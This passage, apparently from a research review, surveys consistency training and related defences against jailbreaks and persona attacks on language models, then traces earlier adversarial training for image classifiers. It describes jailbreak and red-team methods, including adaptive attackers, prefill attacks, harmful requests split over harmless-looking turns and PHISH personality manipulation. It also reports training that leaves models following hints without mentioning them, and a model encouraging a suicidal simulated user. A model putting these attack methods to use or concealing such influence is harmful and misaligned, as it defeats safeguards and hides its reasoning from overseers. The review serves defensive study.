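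Still, the attacker succeeded on at least 88% of requests against every undefended model, and it often beat BCT with the same budget. ACT's advantage over BCT on Qwen3-8B, Phi-4 and Gemma is therefore probably real for attacks of this kind. Researchers could test how far that advantage extends to other attacks by giving the jailbreak attacker the injection attacker's 19,200 attempts and starting it from examples unrelated to PAIR.

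## Training on the model's own responses to wrapped prompts (2026)

Trained attackers succeeded much more often against Shah and colleagues' BCT models than against their ACT models. Two of the same researchers co-wrote *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026). Its method, on-policy consistency training (OPCT), still compares responses but does not use recorded ones. The model answers the wrapped prompt, and a frozen copy of the original model, given only the clean prompt, scores the answer. Trained attackers succeeded on at most 1 of 83 requests against each OPCT model and on as many as 14 against a BCT model. However, the BCT models had much less training material, and one could barely answer ordinary questions afterwards, so OPCT's advantage may be smaller than these results suggest.

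### Why fixed answers may teach too little

When the training data has 100 requests and one recorded refusal for each, a BCT model can reach a low loss by memorizing those refusals and the surface features of the prompts paired with them. Han and colleagues think this is why BCT generalizes poorly, though they did not test for memorization directly.

Recorded refusals also always start well, so training on them doesn't cover what the model should do if an unfamiliar wrapper leads it to start its answer with "Sure". This would fit the earlier finding that BCT models often followed compliant reasoning written by someone else. OPCT trains the model on its own answers, including those that start badly.

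### How OPCT works

1. Give the current model a wrapped prompt and sample several answers.
2. Record the probability that the current model gave each token.
3. Show the original model the clean prompt followed by the same answer, and record the probability it gives each token.
4. Make tokens less likely where the current model's probability is higher than the original's, and more likely where it is lower. Then sample new answers and repeat.

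The quantity to reduce at each token is:

δₜ = log π_θ(yₜ | wrapped prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log π_θ₀(yₜ | clean prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), with y sampled from π_θ(· | wrapped prompt)

Summing this over an answer and averaging over many samples gives the reverse KL divergence between the two models' answers. "Reverse" means the average is over the current model's answers. BCT's loss averages over the original model's answers, so it is never computed on the current model's own mistakes.

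Suppose the wrapped prompt asks a fictional criminal to explain his trade, and the model begins with "Sure, here is". With invented probabilities, and ignoring the comma, the scores might be:

| Word | Current model, wrapped prompt | Original model, clean prompt | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.60 | 0.01 | 4.09 |
| here | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| is | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

Nearly all of the penalty falls on "Sure", where the model starts to comply. If the response had begun with "I", as in "I can't help", and the two probabilities were 0.40 and 0.99, δ would be −0.91 and training would make that refusal more likely.

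The later words get small penalties because, with "Sure" already in its context, the original model also assigns a high probability to an offer of help. With penalties like these, OPCT would mostly teach the model to avoid a bad start, and little about how to recover from one.

OPCT, like BCT and ACT, needs an original model that behaves well on the clean prompt. It doesn't need access to activations, and the two prompts don't have to share any tokens, as they do for ACT.

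### Jailbreak results

Han and colleagues trained three models on 100 HarmBench requests, each paired with a PAIR rewrite, and tested them on 100 others. The static attacks were all role-play or invented scenarios. For the adaptive test, an attacker with the same design as the one in the previous section practised on 15 of the test requests, then had 40 attempts at each of 83 new ones. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

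| Model | Static: none | Static: BCT | Static: OPCT | Adaptive: none | Adaptive: BCT | Adaptive: OPCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 31.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 95 | 16.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.8 | 4.1 | 0.0 | 100 | 12.0 | 1.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 36.2 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 94 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The two methods scored almost the same on the static test. Under adaptive attack, OPCT did clearly better on both Qwen3 models. Across all three models, attacks against OPCT succeeded on one of 249 requests. With 83 requests per model, a model with no successful attacks could still have a true attack success rate of about 4%.

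The attacker's first examples were PAIR jailbreaks too, so this is again a test within one attack family.

### Conflicting figures for BCT

Han and colleagues give four accounts of how BCT did against the trained attackers:

| Part of the paper | Reported result for BCT | ASR this implies |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | Defence succeeds 87% of the time on average | 13% |
| Introduction | Attacker breaks 87% of requests | 87% |
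| Results section | 12% on Qwen3-4B, 4% on Qwen3-8B | 5% on average |
| Appendix | 16.9%, 12.0% and 0.0% | 9.6% on average |

The introduction probably repeats the abstract's 87% with success and failure swapped. The appendix figures are the safest to use because they come with a sample size and match whole numbers of requests (14, 10 and 0 out of 83). The 12% and 4% in the results section may both belong to Qwen3-8B, which had an adaptive rate of 12.0% and a static rate of 4.1%. All four accounts give OPCT a defence success rate of about 99% or higher, so only the size of its lead is uncertain.

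Even the appendix figure of 12% for BCT on Qwen3-8B is well below the 31% that Shah and colleagues found on new requests with the same model and method (30% with the practice requests included). The two set-ups differed in several ways:

| | Han and colleagues | Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite following a written rubric | A model fine-tuned for StrongREJECT |
| Score that counts as a success | 0.75 | 0.5 |
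| Static ASR without a defence | 37.8% | 62.6% |
| Ordinary instructions in training | None reported | 100 |
| Attacker's practice attempts | About 18,000 | About 1,800 |

The higher threshold probably explains part of the gap. The rubric rates how convincing and how specific an answer is, each from 1 to 5. An answer rated 3 on each gets a score of 0.5, which would be a success at the lower threshold but a failure at the higher one. The lower static ASR on the undefended model also suggests stricter scoring, since both tests used PAIR rewrites, though some of the prompts differed.

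The attacker's practice cannot explain the gap, because the more practiced attacker had less success. (The 18,000 is the product of the listed settings of 15 requests, ten repeats, three passes, eight sessions and five rounds.) The lack of ordinary instructions in the training data is a more likely cause, since a model trained only on refusals may refuse more requests of every kind. Rescoring both sets of answers with the same judge and threshold would show how much of the gap remains.

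### Damage to the models

The next table shows scores on GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), MATH-500 (mathematics problems) and IFEval (following exact instructions), in that order. All are percentages.

| Model | No training | BCT | OPCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 41 / 89 / 84 | 39 / 88 / 45 | 43 / 89 / 68 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57 / 81 / 84 | 17 / 57 / 77 | 38 / 59 / 76 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 63 / 91 / 74 | 4 / 7 / 10 | 58 / 88 / 62 |

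BCT badly damaged GPT-OSS, which then scored under 4% on GPQA. Guessing would give about 25%, since each question has four options, so the model must usually have failed to give a usable answer. Han and colleagues mention that it refused too much but give no figures. Its adaptive ASR of zero is therefore not evidence of a good defence, because a model that can hardly answer anything would also fail to answer harmful requests.

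BCT does not always cause this collapse. In the experiment by Shah and colleagues, GPT-OSS lost only about two points on MMLU after BCT and still resisted nearly every attack. Faulty training data is one possible cause of the collapse. While preparing their sycophancy experiment, Han and colleagues found that some recorded GPT-OSS answers had reached the length limit partway through the reasoning. Training on these answers taught the model to skip its reasoning, and it collapsed. They removed such answers from the sycophancy data but do not mention a similar check on the jailbreak data.

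OPCT degraded capabilities less overall, but it still lowered Qwen3-8B's scores by 19 points on GPQA and 22 on MATH-500. Those drops are hard to reconcile with the "minimal capability degradation" in the paper's title.

The amount of training material also differed. On Qwen3-8B, OPCT made 12 passes over the 100 prompts, sampling eight new answers per prompt on each pass, for a total of about 9,600. BCT made six passes over a fixed set of 100 recorded answers. Training all three models took about 16 hours with OPCT and 20 minutes with BCT. Some of OPCT's advantage may come from training on many different answers, regardless of their source. Running BCT with dozens of recorded answers per prompt, mixed with ordinary instructions, could test this.

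OPCT was not compared with ACT. ACT also stopped almost every attack of this kind on Qwen3-8B, so it is unclear whether OPCT is the better defence.

### Refusing the story as well as the request

Han and colleagues did not report how often the jailbreak-trained models refused harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks, though one example in the paper suggests that they should have. The prompt asks for a film scene in which a scammer contacts a victim and tries to trick them. The BCT model writes the scene, while the OPCT model refuses and suggests a film about something more positive. Han and colleagues present this as a failure of BCT, but scammers are common in films, and a screenwriter could reasonably prefer the BCT model.

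The OPCT model behaved as expected from its training. The original model was given a plain request for a phishing script, with no indication that it was for a film, and would refuse it.

The method allows other choices of what to show the original model. In another experiment, Han and colleagues gave it extra information, such as the fact that whole cherry tomatoes are a choking hazard for toddlers. This trained the current model to warn of the danger without a reminder. The paper does not test this approach on personas, but a developer could show the original model the full role-play prompt along with an instruction to stay in character while withholding dangerous details. The original model would then give high probability to such answers, and OPCT would reinforce them.

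### Matching rates instead of words

BCT and OPCT both compare whole answers, so they also train the model's wording and reasoning. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues propose rate-matching consistency training (RMCT), which targets a single behavior. RMCT measures how often the model shows that behavior with and without the wrapper, and uses reinforcement learning to bring the two rates together.

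For sycophancy, the behaviour to count is choosing the answer that a hint favours. The model answers each question 128 times with the hint and 128 times without. Each answer to the hinted version then earns a reward:

r = −(p_wrapped − p_clean) × (T − p_wrapped)

T is 1 if the answer follows the hint and 0 otherwise, and the two p's are the rates at which the model chooses the hinted option with and without the hint. If those rates are 40% and 5%, an answer that follows the hint gets a reward of −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and any other answer gets +0.14. The rewards shrink to zero as the two rates converge.

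Imran and colleagues used BCT and RMCT to train Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B to resist arguments for a wrong option, then tested the models on five other biases. BCT worked better than RMCT on the trained bias. On the held-out biases, the two methods did equally well on Llama, but only RMCT lowered the average bias on GPT-OSS. BCT failed there mainly because it made GPT-OSS more likely to keep a wrong answer planted in its own earlier turn, which was the only bias tested that involved more than one turn of conversation.

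RMCT used 64 training questions, compared with about 2,000 for BCT. But it sampled 256 answers per question, or about 16,000 in total, about four times as many as BCT used.

### Correct hints and hints in new places

In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with BCT, ACT, AttCT and RMCT on the same data. RMCT transferred best to kinds of hint that were not in training. On Gemma, though, much of its lead came from a bias towards answering D, which makes a model seem to resist hints towards A, B and C. When given no hint, the RMCT-trained Gemma answered D on 54% of questions.

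None of the methods taught the models when to trust a hint. Gupta and colleagues took questions that a model got wrong without a hint and added one pointing to either the right answer or a different wrong answer. Before training, the models followed both kinds of hint more than half the time. After training, they followed both much less, and the two drops differed by at most seven percentage points. In the persona experiment, BCT likewise suppressed the Marie Curie persona as completely as the Hitler persona.

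All the training hints came before the question. When Gupta and colleagues moved a hint to the end of the prompt, ACT and AttCT removed less than a tenth of its effect, and BCT made Llama follow it more than before training. RMCT on Llama depended least on the hint's position. Training BCT with hints in four positions made it work for hints at the end too, but on Llama it halved the benefit for hints at the start. These results make it more plausible that a model trained on biographies placed before a question would fail when they come after it, and suggest that training on both positions may reduce the benefit for biographies placed before it.

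In the trained models, hints also still affected the answer through the same few attention heads that earlier work had identified. When Gupta and colleagues overwrote those heads with their values from the clean prompt, this corrected between 60% and 91% of the errors that hints still caused after training. Overwriting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. Training had weakened the effect of hints but left the mechanism in place, so a hint in a new position could still affect the answer.

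These experiments used small models that answered with a single letter, whereas BCT and RMCT were designed for models that reason before answering. The ranking of methods could change with longer answers.

### Influence that the model does not mention

After BCT, a model may still follow a hint but stop mentioning it. Imran and colleagues took questions where adding a hint switched the model's answer to the hinted option, and measured the share of responses that mentioned the hint at all. BCT substantially lowered this share on both models, for the trained bias and on average across the held-out biases. A control trained only on clean prompts stayed close to the original rate. RMCT caused no significant drop on any held-out bias, though it reduced mentions of the trained bias on GPT-OSS.

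This is because the model wrote BCT's targets without seeing the hint, so the targets never mention it, and training penalises any answer that does.

The share of mentions could also fall even if the model discloses a hint's influence as readily as before. Some answers switch by chance, and a model has no reason to mention a hint that did not affect it. If training removes most of the real influence, chance switches make up more of the remaining switches, so the share of mentions falls. This cannot explain the whole result. On GPT-OSS, BCT hardly changed the average rate of switching on held-out biases, yet mentions still fell. On Llama, RMCT reduced switching as much as BCT did, without a significant fall in mentions.

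OPCT may have the same side effect. The original model's prompt leaves out the wrapper, so the model would give a low probability to a thought such as "the user wants this for a novel", and training would discourage that kind of thought. In one printed answer, however, an OPCT-trained GPT-OSS notices that the user wants an argument for a wrong option and declines to give one. Han and colleagues did not measure how often the trained model does this.

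For persona attacks, this weakens two obvious ways to check whether a character has taken hold: asking the model who it is, and reading its reasoning for signs that it is playing someone. Suppose a persona influences 10% of answers, and the model mentions the persona in 80% of those and in no others. If an answer contains no mention, the chance of hidden influence is about 2%. If training cuts mentions to 20% without reducing the influence, the chance rises to about 8%, although the reasoning looks cleaner than before. (These numbers are invented, and the experiment involved hints, not personas.)

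The identity score in the persona experiment is weaker evidence than the alignment score, because it records only what the model says about itself, while the alignment score measures the views the model expresses. A more reliable check would ask the model new questions with and without the persona and count how often its answers move towards the character's known views.

RMCT already trains on a count of this kind. For jailbreaks, it could count only how often the model gives harmful help, so the model could still keep a character's voice and mention the role in its reasoning. Imran and colleagues have so far tested the method only on multiple-choice questions, and they list jailbreaks and persona drift as future work.

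## Long conversations and multi-turn role-play

In the persona and jailbreak tests described so far, the model saw the whole attack in a single prompt. Even the trained attacker that revised its prompts over five rounds started a new conversation with the target each time. Real role-play often develops over many turns, and the model's own earlier replies help keep it in character. None of the consistency-training experiments above tests a trained model in multi-turn role-play.

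The closest test to multi-turn role-play is by Gautam and colleagues, in which BCT kept Gemma 3 27B's responses calm while a user rejected 20 answers in a row. The clean prompt was easy to choose because the user never changed the request, but choosing one for a role-play is much harder.

### Choosing the clean version

Suppose a user asks a model to play a fortune-teller who is never wrong. In its eleventh reply, the model names the winner of next year's cup final, and the user's twelfth message is "And the year after?" Outside the story, the model would say that it can't know. To record a target answer, BCT needs a clean version of this conversation, and there are at least three candidates.

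The simplest clean prompt is the last message alone, but that message may depend on earlier turns. Given only "And the year after?", the original model would ask what the user means, and training on that answer would teach the model to ignore the earlier conversation.

Someone could instead restate the request plainly, as "Who will win the cup final in two years?" The original model would then decline to predict. But the restatement leaves out the story, in which the user wanted a line of dialogue and an invented winner would do no harm. Whoever writes the restatement has to decide what the user is asking for. If a user spreads a harmful request over several innocent-looking turns, whoever restates it has to recognise the harm first, and recognising it is what the training was supposed to teach the model.

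The last candidate for the clean version is the same conversation with the character removed. Deleting the instruction to play Orla is easy, but the model's earlier reply still contains her prediction, so part of the wrapper would remain and the original model might make another prediction. Replacing Orla's replies with refusals would remove that part, but the user's later messages would then respond to statements that are no longer in the conversation.

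The three versions could produce a request for clarification, a refusal and a prediction. In symbols, BCT on conversations would minimise:

L(θ) = −E[ Σₜ log p_θ(rₜ | hₜ) ], with rₜ sampled from p_θ₀(· | c(hₜ))

Here hₜ is the conversation up to turn t, rₜ is the target reply, and c is the rule that turns a conversation into its clean version. For a single prompt, c usually just removes the wrapper, but choosing c for a role-play means deciding how the model should behave.

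The OPCT variant suggested earlier would delete nothing, because the original model would see the full role-play and a safety instruction. The targets would then depend on how well the original model follows that instruction after eleven turns as Orla.

### Twenty rejections in a row

Gautam and colleagues studied conversations in which the user sets one task, then answers every reply with a neutral rejection such as "I don't think that's right, try again". After several rejections, Gemma's replies often start to sound like those of a person in distress. A Gemini model scored each reply from 0 (no negative emotion) to 10 (language that suggests a breakdown).

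The training set had 1,868 pairs, taken from points in conversations where one of Gemma's replies had scored 5 or more. The wrapped prompt was the conversation up to that point, and the target was the original model's answer to the opening task alone. Gemini sometimes adjusted the target's tone. In the notation above, c deletes everything after the first message.

The test used five conversations for each of 25 new requests from real chats and 15 new trick puzzles. The first two columns below show how often the twentieth reply scored 5 or more, and the last column shows the average score over all 20 replies.

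| Training | Distress at turn 20, chat requests | Distress at turn 20, puzzles | Average score, puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.4% | 89.3% | 4.50 |
| Ordinary instructions | 78.4% | 46.7% | 3.20 |
| BCT | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.54 |
| ACT | 89.6% | 86.7% | 5.31 |
| AttCT | 84.8% | 90.7% | 6.11 |
| MLPCT | 88.8% | 94.7% | 5.87 |

BCT eliminated high distress scores at turn 20. In a second version of the test, a system prompt offered the model a command that would supposedly delete it and end the conversation. Before BCT, the model issued the command in 42% of conversations about chat requests and 47% of those about puzzles. After BCT, the rates were 2% and 0%.

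This shows that BCT can change behaviour that builds up over a long conversation. However, the rejections contain no information, so a model that ignored every message after the first would also pass, whereas later messages in a role-play introduce people and events and change what the user is asking for. The trained model could still handle follow-up questions in short conversations, since its score on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn tasks, fell only from 9.48 to 9.10 out of 10.

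The methods that match internal states raised the average score on puzzles. Gautam and colleagues think this happened because most of the tokens they matched had no suitable counterpart in the clean prompt. They matched activations over about 600 tokens, covering the question, the model's latest answer and the user's latest rejection, but the clean prompt contained only the question. They also suspect that only a small part of each activation relates to distress, and that matching all of it dilutes the training signal.

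They did not test either explanation, and ACT may still be able to work on conversations. Irpan and colleagues, who introduced ACT, matched activations on all the tokens that the two prompts share at the end. In the later tests on reasoning models, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell used only about six closing tokens and still got good results against jailbreaks. Any conversation shares those tokens with any clean prompt, so the same approach might work here, although someone would still have to choose the clean prompt.

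### Transfer between threats

If training a model to stay calm also made it resist jailbreaks, or the reverse, developers might not need to train on every kind of long conversation. Gautam and colleagues tested this on three trained versions of Gemma 3 27B, exposing each to threats that version wasn't trained on. The table shows the results from the main text, and lower numbers are better in every column. The prefill column shows how much compliance rises when an attacker writes the start of the model's reply.

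| Trained on | Jailbreak ASR (ClearHarm) | Average distress score | Prefill attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.49 | 4.50 | 0.52 |
| Sycophancy, with MLPCT | 0.47 | 5.91 | 0.34 |
| Jailbreaks, with BCT | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| Rejection, with BCT | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

Gautam and colleagues conclude that training transfers when two threats require the same correction and backfires when they require opposite ones. Jailbreaks and misleading hints both push a model to follow bad cues in the prompt, so learning to resist one should help with the other. They report that BCT on jailbreaks cut the effect of held-out hints by 58%. But rejection and jailbreaks require different responses. A model that learns to stay calm and keep helping a difficult user may also keep helping when it should refuse, which would explain why jailbreak ASR rose from 0.49 to 0.87.

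That rise may not be real. An appendix gives the same two numbers, 0.49 and 0.87, as the share of ClearHarm requests the model refused, and presents the change as a large improvement in safety. If the appendix is right, the ASR after training was about 0.13.

The starting figure doesn't help show which is right, because near 50% the refusal rate and the ASR are almost the same. But the ASRs for the untrained and jailbreak-trained models match another table of attack success rates, while the 0.87 matches only the refusal table, so someone may have copied a refusal rate into a column of ASRs. The main text seems to contain a similar error. It lists the effect of hints after MLPCT as 0.04 of the original, while the per-model results give a remaining rate of 0.039 and a ratio of 0.15. The appendix therefore seems more likely to be right, but only rechecking the model's answers would confirm this.

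The rest of the evidence for this account is also weak. MLPCT on sycophancy raised the distress score to 5.91, but MLPCT on the rejection conversations themselves raised it to 5.87, so the method seems to be responsible rather than a conflict between threats. BCT on jailbreaks made the model much calmer without making it any better at resisting jailbreaks, so a stronger habit of refusing can't explain the calm. Better evidence is that training for calmness made the model more willing to play a tyrant when the persona facts came after a question.

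BCT failed on jailbreaks in more than one model. The next table shows the ASR on three sets of harmful requests, averaged from the per-model results for five models in the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families.

| Training on jailbreaks | ClearHarm | JailbreakBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 23% | 23% |
| BCT | 36% | 23% | 25% |
| MLPCT | 37% | 24% | 25% |
| AttCT | 27% | 16% | 25% |

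(A summary table in the paper also gives jailbreak results for ACT, identical to those for BCT, but the per-model table says that ACT was not tested.)

Only AttCT lowered any of the averages by more than a point, and the reductions came mostly from the two Gemma models. On Qwen3-4B, which refused nearly everything before training, AttCT raised the attack success rate on ClearHarm from 6% to 27%.

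Irpan and colleagues had found that BCT cut the average attack success rate on Gemma 3 27B from 66% to 15%. Gautam and colleagues' much smaller training set may explain why their result differed. They had only 164 usable harmful requests for that model, and trained a small set of added weights for 500 steps. Because BCT did not produce a working jailbreak defence in their experiment, the experiment can't show whether a working one would carry over to long conversations.

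### Human attackers over several turns

Evidence from other defences suggests that single-turn results can be a poor guide to how well a model resists multi-turn attacks. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) hired experienced red teamers, people who look for ways to make a model misbehave, to attack four defended versions of Llama 3 8B. None of the defences is a form of consistency training. Two of them, RR and Cygnet, disrupt the model's internal states when it starts to produce harmful content. LAT trains the model against disturbances to its internal states, and DeRTa trains it to refuse even partway through a harmful answer.

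Each red teamer had up to 30 minutes per request, with no limit on the number of turns. If the first attempt did not fully succeed, a second person could start over. The table compares the red teamers' success on 240 HarmBench requests with that of six automated single-turn attacks. For the automated attacks, a request counts as broken if any of the six succeeded.

| Defence | Six automated attacks | Human red teamers |
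|---|---|---|
| RR | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DeRTa | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| Cygnet | 0.0% (reported by its developers) | 70.4% |

Cygnet looked safest of the four under the automated attacks, but the red teamers broke it more often than they broke RR. Successful attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average, so they did not require unusual patience.

These results don't show how much of the difference came from having several turns. The red teamers also had experience and ingenuity, and could change how random the model's answers were. About 92% of their successful attacks on HarmBench took more than one turn, but they weren't limited to one, so some of those attacks might have worked in a single message. A better comparison would give all the red teamers the same amount of time and let only half of them continue a conversation past the first message.

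The study also reports little about personas. Fictional framing was one of many methods, and in an optional survey some red teamers said it worked well against DeRTa while others found the model resistant to it. One person reported some success against Cygnet by asking it to play certain characters. Li and colleagues described another method as a series of turns that each seem harmless but add up to a harmful request. A plain restatement would be hardest to write automatically for this method.

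### Changing an assigned personality

A persona attack can also work against a character the developer chose. In *Persona Jailbreaking in Large Language Models*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used a system prompt to give eight models a personality, such as that of a highly agreeable tutor, then tried to reverse it using only user messages. Their method, PHISH, supplies personality-test questions with answers that contradict the assigned character. For an agreeable tutor, the messages might include the statement that it finds fault with everything, marked "Very Accurate".

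The models then took a different personality test, which scored each of five traits, such as agreeableness and extraversion, from 1 to 5. The success measure is:

STIR = 100 / (4n) × Σᵢ max(0, dᵢ × (afterᵢ − beforeᵢ))

n is the number of traits under attack, and dᵢ is 1 if the attacker wants to raise trait i and −1 if they want to lower it. If the attacker wants to lower agreeableness and it falls from 5 to 2, the score is 75%.

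On one standard test, PHISH scored 89.9% on GPT-4o, 95.6% on DeepSeek-V3, 79.3% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 45.0% on ChatHaruhi, a model built for playing fixed characters. Filling the prompt with irrelevant text scored under 7% on every model. PHISH outscored every existing jailbreak method adapted to the same task on four of the eight models, on two of them by less than a tenth of a point.

The effect was much smaller outside personality tests. When the models acted as tutors, mental-health assistants or customer-support agents, the attack's success rate reached only about 30%, even on the more vulnerable models. The attack consists of test questions with answers, so part of its success on the tests may come from the model continuing a pattern in the same format. None of these scores measures compliance with harmful requests.

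The main results also come from a single user message that contains all the questions and answers. In a separate test on GPT-4o, Sandhan and colleagues spread them over several turns with five examples in each. The personality shifted further with more turns, but more turns also meant more examples. To find out whether the length of the conversation has its own effect, they would need to compare 50 examples in one message with the same 50 spread over ten turns.

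The three defences tested all work through the prompt. Adding examples of the original personality slowed the change but did not stop it. Warning the model about manipulation worked best at first, but failed once the attack contained enough examples. Paraphrasing the user's messages was unreliable because the paraphrase sometimes kept the attack intact.

Consistency training could be a natural defence here, because the clean version of the prompt is easy to make by keeping the system prompt and deleting the user's questions and answers. But the target answer should stay in the character the developer assigned. A model trained to ignore all personas, as the Hitler-trained model may have been, could drop that character along with the attacker's.

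### Drift and activation capping

A model can also move away from its usual character without any attack. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They recorded each model's average activations while it played 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and while it answered as itself. The Assistant Axis is the direction from the average role to the model answering as itself, and a model's position along it shows how close it is to its usual assistant character.

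Other language models then played users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed near the assistant end during coding and writing tasks, but moved well away from it when a user described emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. In one such conversation, Llama ended up encouraging a simulated user who was talking about suicide.

The user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in the model's position, but only about 10% of the change from one reply to the next. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message and not on where the model was before. If that also holds for role-play, a long story may be dangerous mainly because it lets the user write messages that would make little sense at the start, and less because the model moves steadily further into character. These two explanations are hard to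 separate because each message from the simulated user also depends on what came before.

They also ran a large two-turn test. The first turn put the model in one of the 275 roles and asked an unrelated question, and the second made a harmful request. The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the second reply was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. The role itself also mattered, since an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant but the demon gave more harmful answers.

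As a remedy, Lu and colleagues propose activation capping, which stops the model from moving too far along the axis while it runs:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

h is the activation at one layer, v is the axis with length 1, and ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position along it. τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and the position is 2, the formula adds 3 units of v and brings the position up to 5. If the position is 7, nothing changes. They set τ near the average position of a normal assistant reply and applied the cap at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

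Capping uses the same limit for every prompt, so it works the same way on the first turn and the twelfth. Unlike ACT, it does not need a clean version of the conversation.

The cap reduced harmful answers to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four ability tests. The jailbreaks had succeeded 65% to 89% of the time on the three original models, so a reduction of that size would still leave a success rate of roughly 26% to 35%. These results may overstate the cap's benefit, because Lu and colleagues chose the best setting using the same kind of jailbreaks and don't report testing attacks optimized against the capped model.

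The jailbreak figure comes from single-turn prompts. For longer conversations, the evidence is a handful of case studies in which the researchers replayed the same user messages with the cap switched on. In one, a user had told Qwen to play a broker of inside information. The capped model still accepted the role, but refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives. That is close to the partial invariance that developers want. Because the user messages were fixed in advance, the case studies don't show what would happen if the user responded to the new answers and kept trying.

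The ability tests did not measure role-play either. Requests to write in a particular voice also moved the models away from the assistant end, so a cap might make fiction duller. The axis measures how much the model resembles an assistant, not whether its answers are safe. Technical questions and how-to requests kept the models at the assistant end, so a user who broke a dangerous task into ordinary-looking technical steps might never trigger the cap.

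A direct test would put the original model, a BCT model and a capped model through the same role-plays, with an attacker who can respond to each reply and continue the story. It would need to count harmful help over the whole conversation and check, in harmless stories, whether Madame Orla is still recognisable at turn twelve.

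## Image classifiers trained against known attacks (2014 to 2020)

Researchers tried a form of consistency training on image classifiers several years before they tried it on chat models. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) trained a classifier to give similar outputs for an image and an attacked copy of it. They reported that it labelled 27.9% of attacked images correctly, compared with 1.5% for the best earlier defence. Four months later, in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) ran a longer attack on a model that Kannan's team had released, and the model labelled 0.6% of the attacked images correctly.

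TRADES, a 2019 method, penalises nearly the same kind of disagreement and has largely held up, so the penalty may not have caused the earlier failure. Robustness seems to depend on how well the training searches for attacks.

### Small changes to images

An adversarial example is an image altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. In most of this research, each colour value can change by at most ε. If ε is 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, and a person would hardly notice the difference. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack, so higher is better, the reverse of ASR.

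In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights. In a black-box attack they don't, and often craft the altered image on another model in the hope that it will also fool the target. The cheapest white-box attack, which Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014, takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, x, y) )

L is the classifier's loss on image x with correct label y. The gradient ∇ₓL shows whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the loss, and the attack moves every value by the full ε in that direction. This works well only if the loss keeps rising in roughly a straight line over that distance.

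### Training on one-step attacks

Adversarial training adds attacked images to the training set with their correct labels. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) applied it to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and produced models that were robust to one-step attacks. Some models classified attacked images more accurately than clean ones, because the attack used the correct label to compute each change and the models had learned to recognise the label from the traces this left in the image.

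*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) then tested one of these models with other attacks. The table shows the share of images each model mislabelled at ε = 16. Without an attack, both models mislabelled 22%.

| Attack | Ordinary model | Model trained on one-step attacks |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One step, computed on a different model | 43.8% | 36.3% |
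| Small random step, then one step | 80.0% | 64.8% |

The defence looked excellent against the attack used in training, but taking a small random step before that attack defeated most of the defence. In the second row, an attack computed on a different model did better than one computed on the defended model itself. This was also a warning sign, because an attacker who has the model's weights should do at least as well as one who doesn't.

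The explanation is that training on one-step attacks can reach a low loss in two ways:

- L(θ, x′) ≈ max L ≈ 0, where no permitted change to the image fools the model.
- L(θ, x′) ≪ max L, where harmful changes exist but the one-step attack no longer finds them.

The training had produced the second kind of model. Its loss curved sharply around each image, so its gradient poorly predicted which changes would increase the loss. On the ordinary model, the one-step attack reached about 19% of the loss that an iterative attack found, but on the trained model it reached only 7%. This is gradient masking, in which the model's gradients stop being useful to an attacker although the model is still easy to fool.

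Tramèr and colleagues tried to prevent this by adding attacked images computed on other models with fixed weights, so the model in training could not make those attacks weaker. In tests with black-box attacks computed on models not used in training, the worst error rate fell from 40.8% to 33.4%. One of their models won the first round of a 2017 competition on defending against black-box attacks. But white-box attacks that used several steps, or a random step first, succeeded about as often as before.

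BCT and ACT also train on attacks prepared in advance and don't search for new ones as the model changes. The image results suggest that such a defence can do well against attacks developed elsewhere but fail against attacks designed for it.

### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed training on the worst permitted change to each image:

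min_θ E_{(x,y)} [ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of permitted changes, here every change of at most ε per colour value. The inner part finds the change δ that raises the loss most, and the outer part adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss on the changed image. The consistency objective averages over a list of wrappers, whereas this one uses the worst change in S for each image. If the objective's value is close to zero, no permitted change makes the model misclassify those images.

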